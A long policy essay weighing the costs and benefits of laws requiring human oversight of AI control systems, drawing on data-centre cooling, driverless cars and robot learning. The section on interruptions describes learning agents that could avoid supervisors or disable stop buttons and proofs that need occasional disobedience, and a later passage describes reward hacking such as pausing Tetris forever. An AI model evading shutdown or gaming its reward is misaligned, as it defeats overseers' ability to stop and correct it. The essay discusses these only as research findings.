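The operators also kept considerable control. They defined the safety constraints, and the AI discarded low-confidence actions. A local control system checked each instruction again before carrying it out. If the AI broke a constraint, the plant automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could leave AI control at any time and return to the old rules, and their commands overrode the AI's. These were among eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list. Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for greater reliability.

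Google stopped requiring operators to approve each action but kept them supervising the system, which moved them from "in the loop" to "on the loop." A law that required approval of every action would have forbidden the 2018 system, while a ban on unsupervised operation would have allowed it as long as someone was actually monitoring it. The difference matters in energy policy because, as *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems* (2026) notes, government assessments, nuclear regulators and European law call for human oversight of AI that acts on energy infrastructure. Legislators can require that oversight without making a person approve an action every five minutes.

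### Results from later systems

Luo and colleagues made a better comparison than Google's announcement did. They tested AI cooling control at a university and a commercial complex, switching daily between the AI and the supplier's usual rule-based controller so that both faced similar weather. Energy use was about 9 per cent lower under the AI at one site and 13 per cent lower at the other. The building's own management system checked each action and could change it. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,000 hours of AI control in a working data centre saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit.

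AI now also controls some heavier industry. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents directly run the removal of acid gas. Yokogawa (2025), the company that supplied them, reported initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the chemical used in the process, and about 5 per cent in power. It also reported that operators intervened by hand much less often. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep that system's safety functions. Yokogawa published these results while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

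Energy savings from automating similar jobs can differ a lot. Kanukolanu (2026), in *Telecom has reached Level 4 autonomy in live networks*, reports that automatic control saved about 20 per cent of the energy used by a Japanese mobile operator's radio network. Kanukolanu is head of sales at the operator's technology arm. In Denmark, a comparable system on TDC NET's network cut the energy needed to transmit a gigabyte by roughly 5 per cent, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*. A regulator therefore can't estimate the cost of an approval duty at one site simply by using the percentage saved at another.

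### Good outputs that never take effect

When a reviewer blocks a good output, the loss is the benefit that output would have brought. The error rate already includes some of this loss. If a regulator has counted a wrongly refused loan as an error, counting the applicant's lost benefit again would overstate the loss from oversight.

But blocking an AI's proposal often leaves no error to count. If an operator rejects a proposed cooling change, the plant keeps its old settings, the servers stay cool, and the only effect is a higher electricity bill. If an AI would save 14 per cent and cautious operators reject a quarter of its proposals, the site loses about 3.5 percentage points of the saving, assuming the rejected proposals were no worse than the rest.

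Both that assumption and the AI can fail. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares AI control with fixed rules. In a 90-day simulation, the AI cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In three days of real operation, costs were 8.6 cents with the AI and 8.3 with the rules, and the AI did worse on security of supply and energy efficiency. Three days is too short to establish which controller is better in the long run, but an estimate of the cost of human approval based on the simulation would have included a saving that did not occur in the real trial.

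### Lives lost by waiting

The fourth cost, late arrival, could be much larger than the others. The standard example is road deaths. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from the American research institute RAND, describes a model that compares future road deaths with and without automated vehicles. Users supply the assumptions, including how fast the vehicles spread and improve, how much travel grows, and how safe ordinary cars are, and the model calculates the deaths.

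RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined:

| | Early release | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
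| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore results in about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. No such car went on sale in 2020, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact dates.

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that are 10 per cent safer and cover a tenth of all miles would save roughly 370 lives a year. If they were 90 per cent safer and covered 80 per cent of miles, they would save roughly 26,600. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on the assumptions that the cars become far safer than they are at launch and that most people end up using them. Early release saves more lives than waiting mainly because the cars take decades to spread, and it starts that process 20 years sooner.

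In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves report that waiting for cars to be 75 or 90 per cent safer did not lead to fewer long-term deaths than deploying them sooner under any conditions they explored. The two policies had about equal results only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible because the software learns largely from miles on the road.

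A public backlash could reverse the ranking. Kalra said that a crash caused by even a relatively safe automated vehicle might bring the industry to a halt, and that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The model's result also depends on being able to tell when a car is 10 per cent safer. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted method for doing this, and if regulators misjudged a car that was actually 10 per cent more dangerous, early release would increase deaths from the first day. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was then president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the peer-reviewed report.

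Other critics object to counting only total deaths. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a net reduction in harm a starting point, not the final answer. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* discusses a Law Commission recommendation against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. A fleet that saved 100 car occupants and killed 20 extra pedestrians would count as an improvement in RAND's model, but pedestrians might reasonably object that they had not agreed to the added risk.

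A more basic limitation for a legislator considering an oversight mandate is that Kalra and Groves compared safety thresholds for selling a car, not cars with and without a supervising driver. A truck with a mandatory driver can still operate and may still prevent crashes. The harm from the mandate depends on how much it slows the spread of such trucks, which users would have to enter as an assumption because the model cannot estimate it.

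### Lobel's case for a duty to automate

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the law should sometimes require automation and even forbid human intervention.

The argument starts from a complaint about a double standard. Public debate treats AI's failures in absolute terms, Lobel says, when the useful question is whether the machine does better than the people now doing the job. Lobel blames this partly on familiar biases, such as a preference for the status quo and people's tendency to overrate their own performance. Lawmakers should instead compare machines with humans on six points:

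- performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how far each can expand to serve more people
- how opaque its decisions are and how well anyone can explain them
- how easily people can trace and detect its failures
- its prospects for learning and improvement
- the liability rules that apply to it

Lobel's shorter version, *The Case for Automation Rights*, adds the protection of rights and liberties. Lobel argues that where the machine does better, people should have a right to demand it and organisations a duty to use it. Lobel also wants lawmakers to consider whether a self-driving truck is safe separately from what happens to truckers' jobs.

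The comparison is good practice, and any regulator could adopt it without accepting the rest. But some unequal treatment of machines is reasonable, because a software fault may be present in every vehicle that runs the same version, while a tired driver endangers only the people near one vehicle.

Lobel's examples support the stronger proposals less well. One is the statistic that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes. Even if that is right, automation wouldn't necessarily prevent 94 per cent of them, because the figure leaves out the errors machines would make and the crashes human drivers avoid. The National Academies' *driverless motor vehicles not yet ready for prime time* says more cautiously that more than 90 per cent of crashes "involve" driver error.

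According to the same National Academies article, airliners still carry pilots because designers have no satisfactory answer to what happens when the automation fails or meets circumstances they did not anticipate. The pilots don't approve each small adjustment but can take over, which is also the arrangement Google chose for its cooling. This casts doubt on Lobel's use of aviation as an example. Lobel cites a rule that lets aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they use autopilot, and says it takes humans out of the loop.

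Lobel writes that the evidence shows algorithms such as COMPAS reduce overall racial bias in criminal justice, while acknowledging that their use has caused debate. That evidence is too contested to support a legal duty. In the pretrial study described earlier, a risk score alone would have done worse than the judge. That study didn't test COMPAS at sentencing, so it doesn't refute Lobel, but it shows why a legislature should want evidence about the particular tool and decision.

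Lobel cites research by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools improved child welfare caseworkers' abilities. This supports giving caseworkers the tools, but not removing the caseworkers, who in the American trial described earlier seem to have contributed information the algorithm lacked. Another example, a JPMorgan Chase program that reads loan agreements in seconds, is evidence of speed but not of accuracy.

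Lobel is most persuasive on clearing criminal records. Many people in the United States have a legal right to clear a record but never apply. Colleen Chien, whose work Lobel cites, proposes that the state clear these records automatically. Where the law already settles who is eligible, a human reviewer has little to add and requiring an application mostly keeps people from getting what they are owed, so a duty to automate makes sense. That duty would not require a ban on human intervention, since letting a clerk correct a mistaken identity would not harm anyone else's claim.

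Justifying a ban on intervention also requires showing that people's wrong overrides do more harm than their corrections prevent, even counting rare catastrophes. Lobel gives no example that shows this. Where someone does show it, a legislator could forbid people to override individual decisions but still let them shut the system down.

### Whether mandates slow innovation

Lobel also says that American aviation regulations held back drone delivery services by requiring operators to keep their drones in sight. A drone that must stay in view can't deliver to the next town. Requiring a driver in every truck likewise removes most of the savings from driverless freight. These examples are enough to show that an oversight mandate can stop a particular product.

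The claim that mandates slow innovation is broader. A company barred from running driverless trucks in one state might run them in another, put more effort into remote supervision, or give up. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare launches, investment or new firms before and after a mandate, and then compare the change with what happened in similar places that had no mandate.

Much of the argument concerns regulation in general. Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint* defends "permissionless innovation", a policy of leaving new technology mostly unrestricted and dealing with harms afterwards. It credits this policy for part of America's success in AI and says that more cautious countries, particularly in Europe, lost talent. That may be true, but *Counterpoint* does not separate the effect of regulation from other differences between America and Europe, and oversight mandates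 are only a small part of regulation. It also cites an estimate by the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, that a 5 per cent regulatory delay to driverless cars would cause 15,500 additional deaths and a 25 per cent delay 112,400. These figures assume a delay, so they can't show how much delay, if any, a particular mandate causes. Zipper (2026) is sceptical of the argument that regulators who hold back driverless cars are in effect killing people.

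Supporters of regulation reply that safeguards help new technology to spread, because people adopt what they trust. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) give the example of aviation in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. The risk of a fatal crash on an American or Canadian flight was about 1 in 25,000 in 1959, and in recent years the risk in the United States or EU has been about 1 in 29 million. Regulators tightened safety rules over the same period, and flying became an ordinary way to travel. But aircraft and navigation also improved greatly, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from regulation. Most of those rules also didn't put a person in charge of a machine. Eguiluz and colleagues share Green's worry that ill-equipped overseers could be worse than none.

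The evidence about trust doesn't clearly favour mandates either. Kalra's warning about a backlash suggests that a cautious start could protect a technology from its first bad accident, but Lobel argues that requiring a human to make the final decision can confirm people's fears of machines that are in fact safer. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), an analysis of public comments on driverless taxis in San Francisco, found signs that riding in the cars might make them seem less threatening. A ban on driverless rides would deny people that experience. However, people who chose to ride in one and then wrote to a regulator about it may well have been less worried than their neighbours to begin with.

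## Training systems on data gathered without supervision

An oversight mandate can also slow a system's improvement. Many AI systems learn from records of what they did and what happened next. If a supervisor steps in before the system's choice takes effect, nobody finds out what the effect would have been. Data with such gaps is called censored. Supervisors step in when a situation looks dangerous, so the gaps are concentrated in the situations the system has most to learn from.

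### What a takeover hides

Suppose a self-driving truck has 1,000 hard encounters, such as a car cutting in too close. The driver takes over in 900 of them. The truck handles the other 100 alone and fails once.

The company might report a failure rate of 1 per cent, but it does not know what the truck would have done in the other 900 encounters, in which the driver intervened. If the truck would have handled them all, its true failure rate is one in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. If it would have failed in them all, the rate is 90.1 per cent. The driver probably left the truck alone in the easier encounters, so the 1 per cent figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

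The driver's work is just as hard to judge. A takeover that prevented a crash looks the same in the log as one where the truck was about to brake anyway. So the company cannot calculate the driver's rates of correction and wrong override (c and f in the earlier formula) for the encounters that matter most. Counting takeovers does not help much either, because if they fall from 900 to 500, the truck may have improved or the driver may have stopped paying attention.

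Takeovers produce some useful data. They show where a person lost confidence in the truck and what the person did instead, which the truck can learn to copy.

### The same problem in bail and lending

Courts have a similar gap in their records. When a judge refuses bail, nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. A model trained on the released defendants learns how people behave when a judge has chosen to release them, which may differ from how the rest would have behaved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

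Lenders have the same problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and content moderation.

Some records contain misleading outcomes. A defendant held in jail appears in court because of the detention, so the appearance is not evidence that the defendant would have come voluntarily. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that training on such records without allowing for this can perpetuate historical bias.

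*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one proposed way to fill in the missing outcomes. If several decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the researcher assumes that those cases would have turned out badly. This may help to train a model, but it cannot help to evaluate an oversight mandate, because it assumes that the humans were right.

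The case for gathering data without supervision is stronger for driving than for lending. A truck driving alone produces data on how each of its manoeuvres ends. When a person or an algorithm refuses a loan, no one finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so removing the human would not solve the problem in lending.

### Why copying an expert is not enough

A company could avoid the gaps by training its system only on expert behaviour, such as recordings of good drivers. But good drivers seldom get into bad positions, so a system that drifts too close to the kerb has no examples of how to recover. It may then make another error, which takes it further from the situations in its training data.

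Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) calculate how an imitating system's errors can accumulate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the system errs on a fraction ε of steps in situations the expert also met. Over a task of T steps, it has about Tε chances to leave the expert's path. After leaving, it might get every remaining step wrong, up to T of them. The expected number of errors can therefore be as high as T × Tε, or T²ε.

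With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a task of 100 steps could produce up to 10 errors, although multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives only 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the limit to 40. These are worst cases, and many tasks produce fewer errors, but Ross and colleagues note that some problems show this quadratic growth.

Their remedy is called Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger:

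1. An expert performs the task, and the system learns to copy the expert.
2. The system performs the task itself and records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. The system retrains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

The system now learns how to recover from its own mistakes. The limit on its extra errors falls to roughly uTε, where ε is now its error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the number of extra errors that one wrong action would lead to if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the expert could get back on course in a few steps, u is small and the limit grows in proportion to T, the length of the task. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. Ross and colleagues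 tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a ruined run does no harm.

DAgger is good evidence that a system should learn from situations its own actions lead to. It is weaker evidence for removing people, since an expert still has to supply the correct actions. That expert was a person in the racing game and a planning program in Super Mario Bros. The expert can also be present while the system acts, and in one version takes control part of the time, but less often as training goes on. DAgger conflicts most with a requirement that a person approve every action. If that person vetoes each error before it happens, the system stays on the expert's path and never reaches the situations it needs to learn from.

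### How interruptions bias what a system learns

A system can also learn the wrong behavior from being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement, meaning that it tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. It gets 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which matters more to its owner. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

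A robot could similarly learn to avoid its supervisor or disable its stop button if doing so led to more reward. Deleting the interrupted trips from its records would not solve the problem, because, as Orseau and Armstrong point out, this is likely to introduce another bias.

Their solution is to treat the shutdown as an action forced on the robot, and not as part of the world it is learning about. Whether that works depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. After each action, they update the table using the reward just received plus an estimate of what will follow:

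- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is a discount on later rewards. If we ignore it and give the robot no reward for walking outside, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, because the best next action is to carry a box. Sarsa's updates use a value of 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, when the next action is a forced shutdown, so its estimate settles at about 0.5. The robot therefore goes outside under Q-learning and stays in under Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, so that when someone interrupts the robot, the update uses the action the robot would have chosen.

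*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents. It describes the goal as a system that learns an equally good policy whether or not people interrupt its training.

This result removes the bias from interruptions, but it does not supply the missing outcomes. If a person shut the robot down every time it went outside, even Q-learning would never learn the value of carrying a box. Orseau and Armstrong's proof therefore requires the robot to sometimes carry on after someone presses the button, though the chance that it obeys rises towards certainty as it learns. Occasional disobedience might be tolerable in a warehouse, but no regulator would accept it in a truck. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the robot can always get from any situation to any other, so it does not apply where fatal crashes are possible.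 Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every learning method could be made safe to interrupt.

### What robots and driverless fleets have learned by themselves

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience, whereas earlier systems learned mostly from text and examples that people produced. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the idea to Sutton's 2019 argument that machines that improve themselves with large amounts of computing power tend to outperform those built on human intuitions. The prediction by itself has little bearing on oversight mandates, because agents can gain much of this experience in games, mathematics or simulations, where failures harm nobody.

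Robots are a better test of training on data gathered without supervision. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one test, a robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier version of the model often failed. After two rounds of training, each on 600 attempts made without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

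For harder jobs, such as assembling cardboard boxes, Amin and colleagues mixed 600 unaided attempts with 360 that included human corrections in each round. They found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes but less useful for refining details. Interventions disrupt what the robot is doing, vary in quality from person to person, and do little to improve qualities such as overall speed.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also combined unaided attempts with human interventions. Their 16 robots averaged a 95 per cent success rate on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea.

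The largest of these experiments separates the contributions of human and robot experience more clearly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used fleets of up to 96 robots on five tasks, such as folding clothes and packing a phone into its box:

| Stage of training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| After human demonstrations | 36.3% |
| After human corrections as well | 81.0% |
| After learning from the robots' own attempts | 97.3% |

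The robots' final success rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than that of people doing the same tasks by remote control. Human teaching produced most of the gain, but the robots' own attempts removed 86 per cent of the remaining failures.

Training robots on more of their own data does not always improve them. The researchers used each failure to find successful attempts that had passed through a similar situation, and trained the robots more on those parts. With 16 robots packing phones, this method raised the success rate from 79.2 to 86.7 per cent. When the researchers instead trained on successful attempts chosen at random, the rate fell to 64.2 per cent. Training with only eight robots also made performance worse on two of the tasks.

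In the 96-robot run, operators still monitored safety, marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, but they did not correct the robots' actions. The robots therefore had humans on the loop throughout, as Google's cooling system did, and only a requirement that humans approve each action would have stopped the experiment.

Other researchers are automating more of the human work. In *PlayWorld* (2026), one AI model proposes things to do with the objects in front of a robot and another carries them out, so the robot can collect data for long periods, including overnight. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), an AI agent takes over when a robot gets into difficulty, and the robot learns from the agent's recoveries. As with DAgger on Super Mario Bros., a machine can be the teacher if it is good enough at the task.

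Driverless taxis gather data on a much larger scale. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven one million miles with nobody behind the wheel by January 2023. By June 2026 the total was more than 270 million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) puts the current rate at about 50 million miles a quarter.

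Waymo uses an automated "critic" to search its driving records for poor behaviour. The company then generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation before release. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that no amount of simulation, manual driving or driving with a test driver can replicate what the software encounters when it is fully in charge.

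Waymo has a commercial interest in that claim, and the article does not compare software trained with and without driverless miles. The company's history also limits the claim. According to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, by the end of that first million the company was drawing on tens of millions of miles on public roads and tens of billions in simulation. Its cars must therefore have learned almost entirely from other kinds of data before they could drive without a human. Driverless miles were not necessary to produce a good car, though they may be the best way to improve one.

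### Objections to learning without supervision

A system that learns from its failures has to be allowed to fail, and some failures harm people outside the project. A laboratory pays for the phone its robot drops, but a self-driving truck that pulls into too small a gap may injure a family in another car, who gain nothing from the company's data. Engineers can reduce the danger by limiting what the system may try, as Google did with its cooling controller, but tighter limits also reduce what it can learn.

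Recording a failure doesn't always lead to a repair. Sataua reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November 2026, even though Waymo had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. After California barred its driverless cars from freeways, Waymo continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel, so it evidently expects to learn something about this problem from supervised driving.

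Data gathered without supervision is useful for training only if something identifies the mistakes. Some mistakes are as obvious as a dropped phone, but nobody may notice when an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit. Michigan's MIDAS software accused people of fraud for years without human involvement, and handling all those cases did not make it accurate.

Waymo uses an automated critic to evaluate its software's driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that without a good critic, the software would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the critic from the same underlying model, so they may share the same weaknesses. If that model does not recognise a certain kind of roadworks, the software may drive into them, the critic may not flag the error, and the simulator may never test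 for it. People could find some of these errors by checking a random sample of journeys afterwards, without supervising the cars as they drive.

Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. If a lender's model has few records from one district and refuses everyone who lives there, the lender gets no new repayment data from that district, so the next model has no evidence that the first was wrong. A human loan officer can start the same feedback loop, but an unsupervised system can apply one error to every applicant at once, with nobody to make an exception.

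Another danger is reward hacking, in which the system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Orseau and Armstrong cite a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so that it would never lose. A person watching would have noticed at once. Supervision is a weaker defence when the reward is a person's approval, since an agent could then learn which requests tired users accept without reading them.

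A driverless car's cameras record pedestrians and neighbours who never agreed to help train it. This is a reasonable objection to collecting the data, but a poor argument for banning unsupervised operation, because a car with a driver carries the same cameras. Limits on what data companies may keep and how they may use it would protect people with or without a driver in the car. Removing drivers does worsen the problem if it puts more cars on the road.

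### Filling the gaps while keeping the supervisor

Companies have several ways to learn what a system would have done without letting it act alone in public.

**Shadow mode** means running the software silently while a person does the job. In a truck, the software computes a steering angle or braking force, and engineers later compare it with what the driver did. This puts nobody at risk and can expose gross errors, such as a failure to see a stopped car. But when the two differ, the comparison doesn't show which was right or what would have followed from the software's choice. Shadow mode also hides the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues describe, such as a drift towards the kerb over ten seconds, because the driver keeps the truck in a good position throughout. Software with an excellent record in shadow mode may therefore still drive poorly on its own.

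**Simulating what follows a takeover** addresses this directly. Engineers reconstruct the scene at the moment the driver stepped in and let the software continue in a virtual copy. Waymo warns that replaying the recorded traffic is not enough, because the other cars then don't respond to what the software does. If the software brakes, the car behind stays on its recorded path and may drive straight through the simulated car. In a "closed-loop" simulation, the other road users react to the software's driving.

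A simulation of the 900 takeovers might indicate that the truck would have failed in 45 of them. Adding the one real failure gives a rate of 4.6 per cent, which is far more informative than a range from 0.1 to 90.1 per cent. But if the simulator misses half the failures, the true rate is 9.1 per cent. The company can check the simulator against the 100 encounters that the truck handled by itself, whose outcomes are known. This check is limited because those encounters were probably easier, and the simulator may be least accurate in the dangerous ones.

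**Closed test sites** reveal real physical outcomes without anyone getting hurt. A company can send a truck with an empty driver's seat towards an inflatable car and see whether the truck stops. But engineers can stage only the situations they have thought of, and a few hundred tests cannot reproduce the variety of a public road. This limitation matters less for robots, since a laboratory table can closely resemble the table where the robot will work.

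**Off-policy evaluation** uses records of one decision-maker's choices to estimate how another would have done. It gives extra weight to the recorded cases in which the new system would have made the same choice. If a supervisor had left the truck alone in a tenth of encounters chosen at random, each of those 100 encounters would stand for ten, and one failure among them would imply about 10 in 1,000. But in the original example the driver did not choose at random. If the driver takes over every time a cyclist is near, the log contains no unsupervised encounters with cyclists to weight, and no statistical method can recover them.

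Some courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can take the defendants a lenient judge released, have an algorithm pick the riskiest to detain until the overall detention rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the crimes committed by those still free with the crimes committed by those the stricter judge released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* reports that algorithms outperformed some judges in a comparison of this sort. The method provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

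A company can create the randomness itself by asking supervisors not to intervene in a small random share of cases. Suppose the driver lets the truck continue in 45 of the 900 encounters, and it fails in two. The best estimate is that it would have failed in about 40 of the 900, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 5 to 136. A lender can afford to do this, since approving a few doubtful loans at random costs a predictable amount of money. A trucking company would be deliberately exposing people to encounters that the driver thought dangerous.

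### When unsupervised data is necessary

Supervision makes the data incomplete only when the supervisor intervenes. A person who watches and does nothing leaves the record complete, as the operators of the 96 robots did. Where failures do little damage and can be reversed, a company can get the same data by telling supervisors to wait, so the only advantage of unsupervised operation is that it is cheaper.

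Gathering data without supervision can be much cheaper. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 50 million miles a quarter take two million hours, so putting a person in every car would require about 4,400 people working 35 hours a week. That would be a heavy expense and might keep the fleet much smaller, but the data could still be collected. A regulator should count the expense, along with the reviewers' time, as part of the cost of a mandate, and not accept it as proof that the system cannot learn under supervision.

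Unsupervised data becomes necessary in two circumstances. One is when people behave differently because nobody is supervising the system. Pedestrians may test a car they can see is empty, and a police officer may not know how to direct it. A company cannot fully observe these reactions with a driver in the seat, although it could learn a good deal by hiding the driver or watching from a distance.

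The other case is when a responsible supervisor would always step in and no simulation or test site predicts the outcome well. The missing data is then hardest to replace and most dangerous to collect. Needing it does not by itself justify the risk. A company can first use simulation and closed sites to find and fix the failures they reveal, then let the system act alone where a mistake would do the least harm, such as at low speed or on a quiet road. Demonstrating that the system is safe can take far more unsupervised operation than the system needs for learning.

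The wording of a mandate affects how much training data is lost. Colorado's bill would have required the driver to prevent illegal driving as well as unsafe driving. The driver would have interrupted harmless errors, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit on an empty road, as well as deadly ones, so the outcomes of both would have gone unrecorded. A rule that required intervention only to prevent harm would keep the driver in the cab and still let the truck learn from its smaller mistakes.

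## How much unsupervised operation it takes to show that a system is safe

A regulator will usually want proof that a self-driving truck is safe before letting it drive with an empty cab. But most of the company's evidence comes from trips with a driver on board, which measure the safety of the truck and driver together. Suppose a truck would crash 20 times in a million miles by itself, and its driver prevents 19 of those crashes. The company records one crash per million miles. It would record the same figure for a truck that would crash once in a million miles by itself and whose driver prevents no crashes. Trips without a driver would distinguish the two trucks, but the regulator has not allowed them yet.

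Simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over helps, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator. The regulator still has to decide how many miles without a driver would be enough to show that the system is safe.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability r on each trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate r would complete it only 5 per cent of the time:

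(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when r is small, ln(1 − r) is about −r. For example, if a system makes 300 loan decisions without an error, we can rule out an error rate above 1 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence.

"95 per cent confident" means that a system failing at exactly rate r would pass the test one time in 20, not that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. A stricter regulator could ask for 99 per cent confidence, which takes about 4.6/r trials. Each failure during the test also raises the number of trials needed for 95 per cent confidence, to about 4.7/r after one failure, 6.3/r after two and 7.8/r after three.

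### Kalra and Paddock's mileage estimates

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

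That is the minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20 per cent, and to show that they were better than people if they really were 20 per cent better:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
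|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the injury rate takes far fewer miles than measuring the death rate because injuries are about 70 times as common. The figures in the second row depend on how many failures a tester has to see. The margin of error on a count of x failures is about 1.96/√x of the count, so a margin of 20 per cent requires 96 failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

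The third row depends heavily on how much better the car is. If H is the human rate and λ the car's true rate, the distance needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent and 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. As λ approaches H, the distance grows without limit. A car with a 5 per cent lower death rate would need 215 billion miles.

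A regulator might instead set a much lower threshold, as California has. If a truck drives 500,000 miles without a death, the zero-failure rule excludes only death rates above 3/500,000, or 600 per 100 million miles, which is about 550 times the human rate. If there are no injuries either, the rule excludes only injury rates above about eight times the human rate. If a driver sits in the cab throughout, these limits apply only to the truck and driver together.

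Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now drives about 50 million miles a quarter and could cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. It reached that scale by putting driverless cars into service before anyone had statistical proof of their fatality rate.

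### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In an update that September, Waymo estimated that its cars had been in 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It estimated that they had been in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury.

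The first of these percentages rests on a small number of crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, or about 3 instead of the 58 expected of human drivers. Given chance variation, a count of 3 is consistent with an underlying average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

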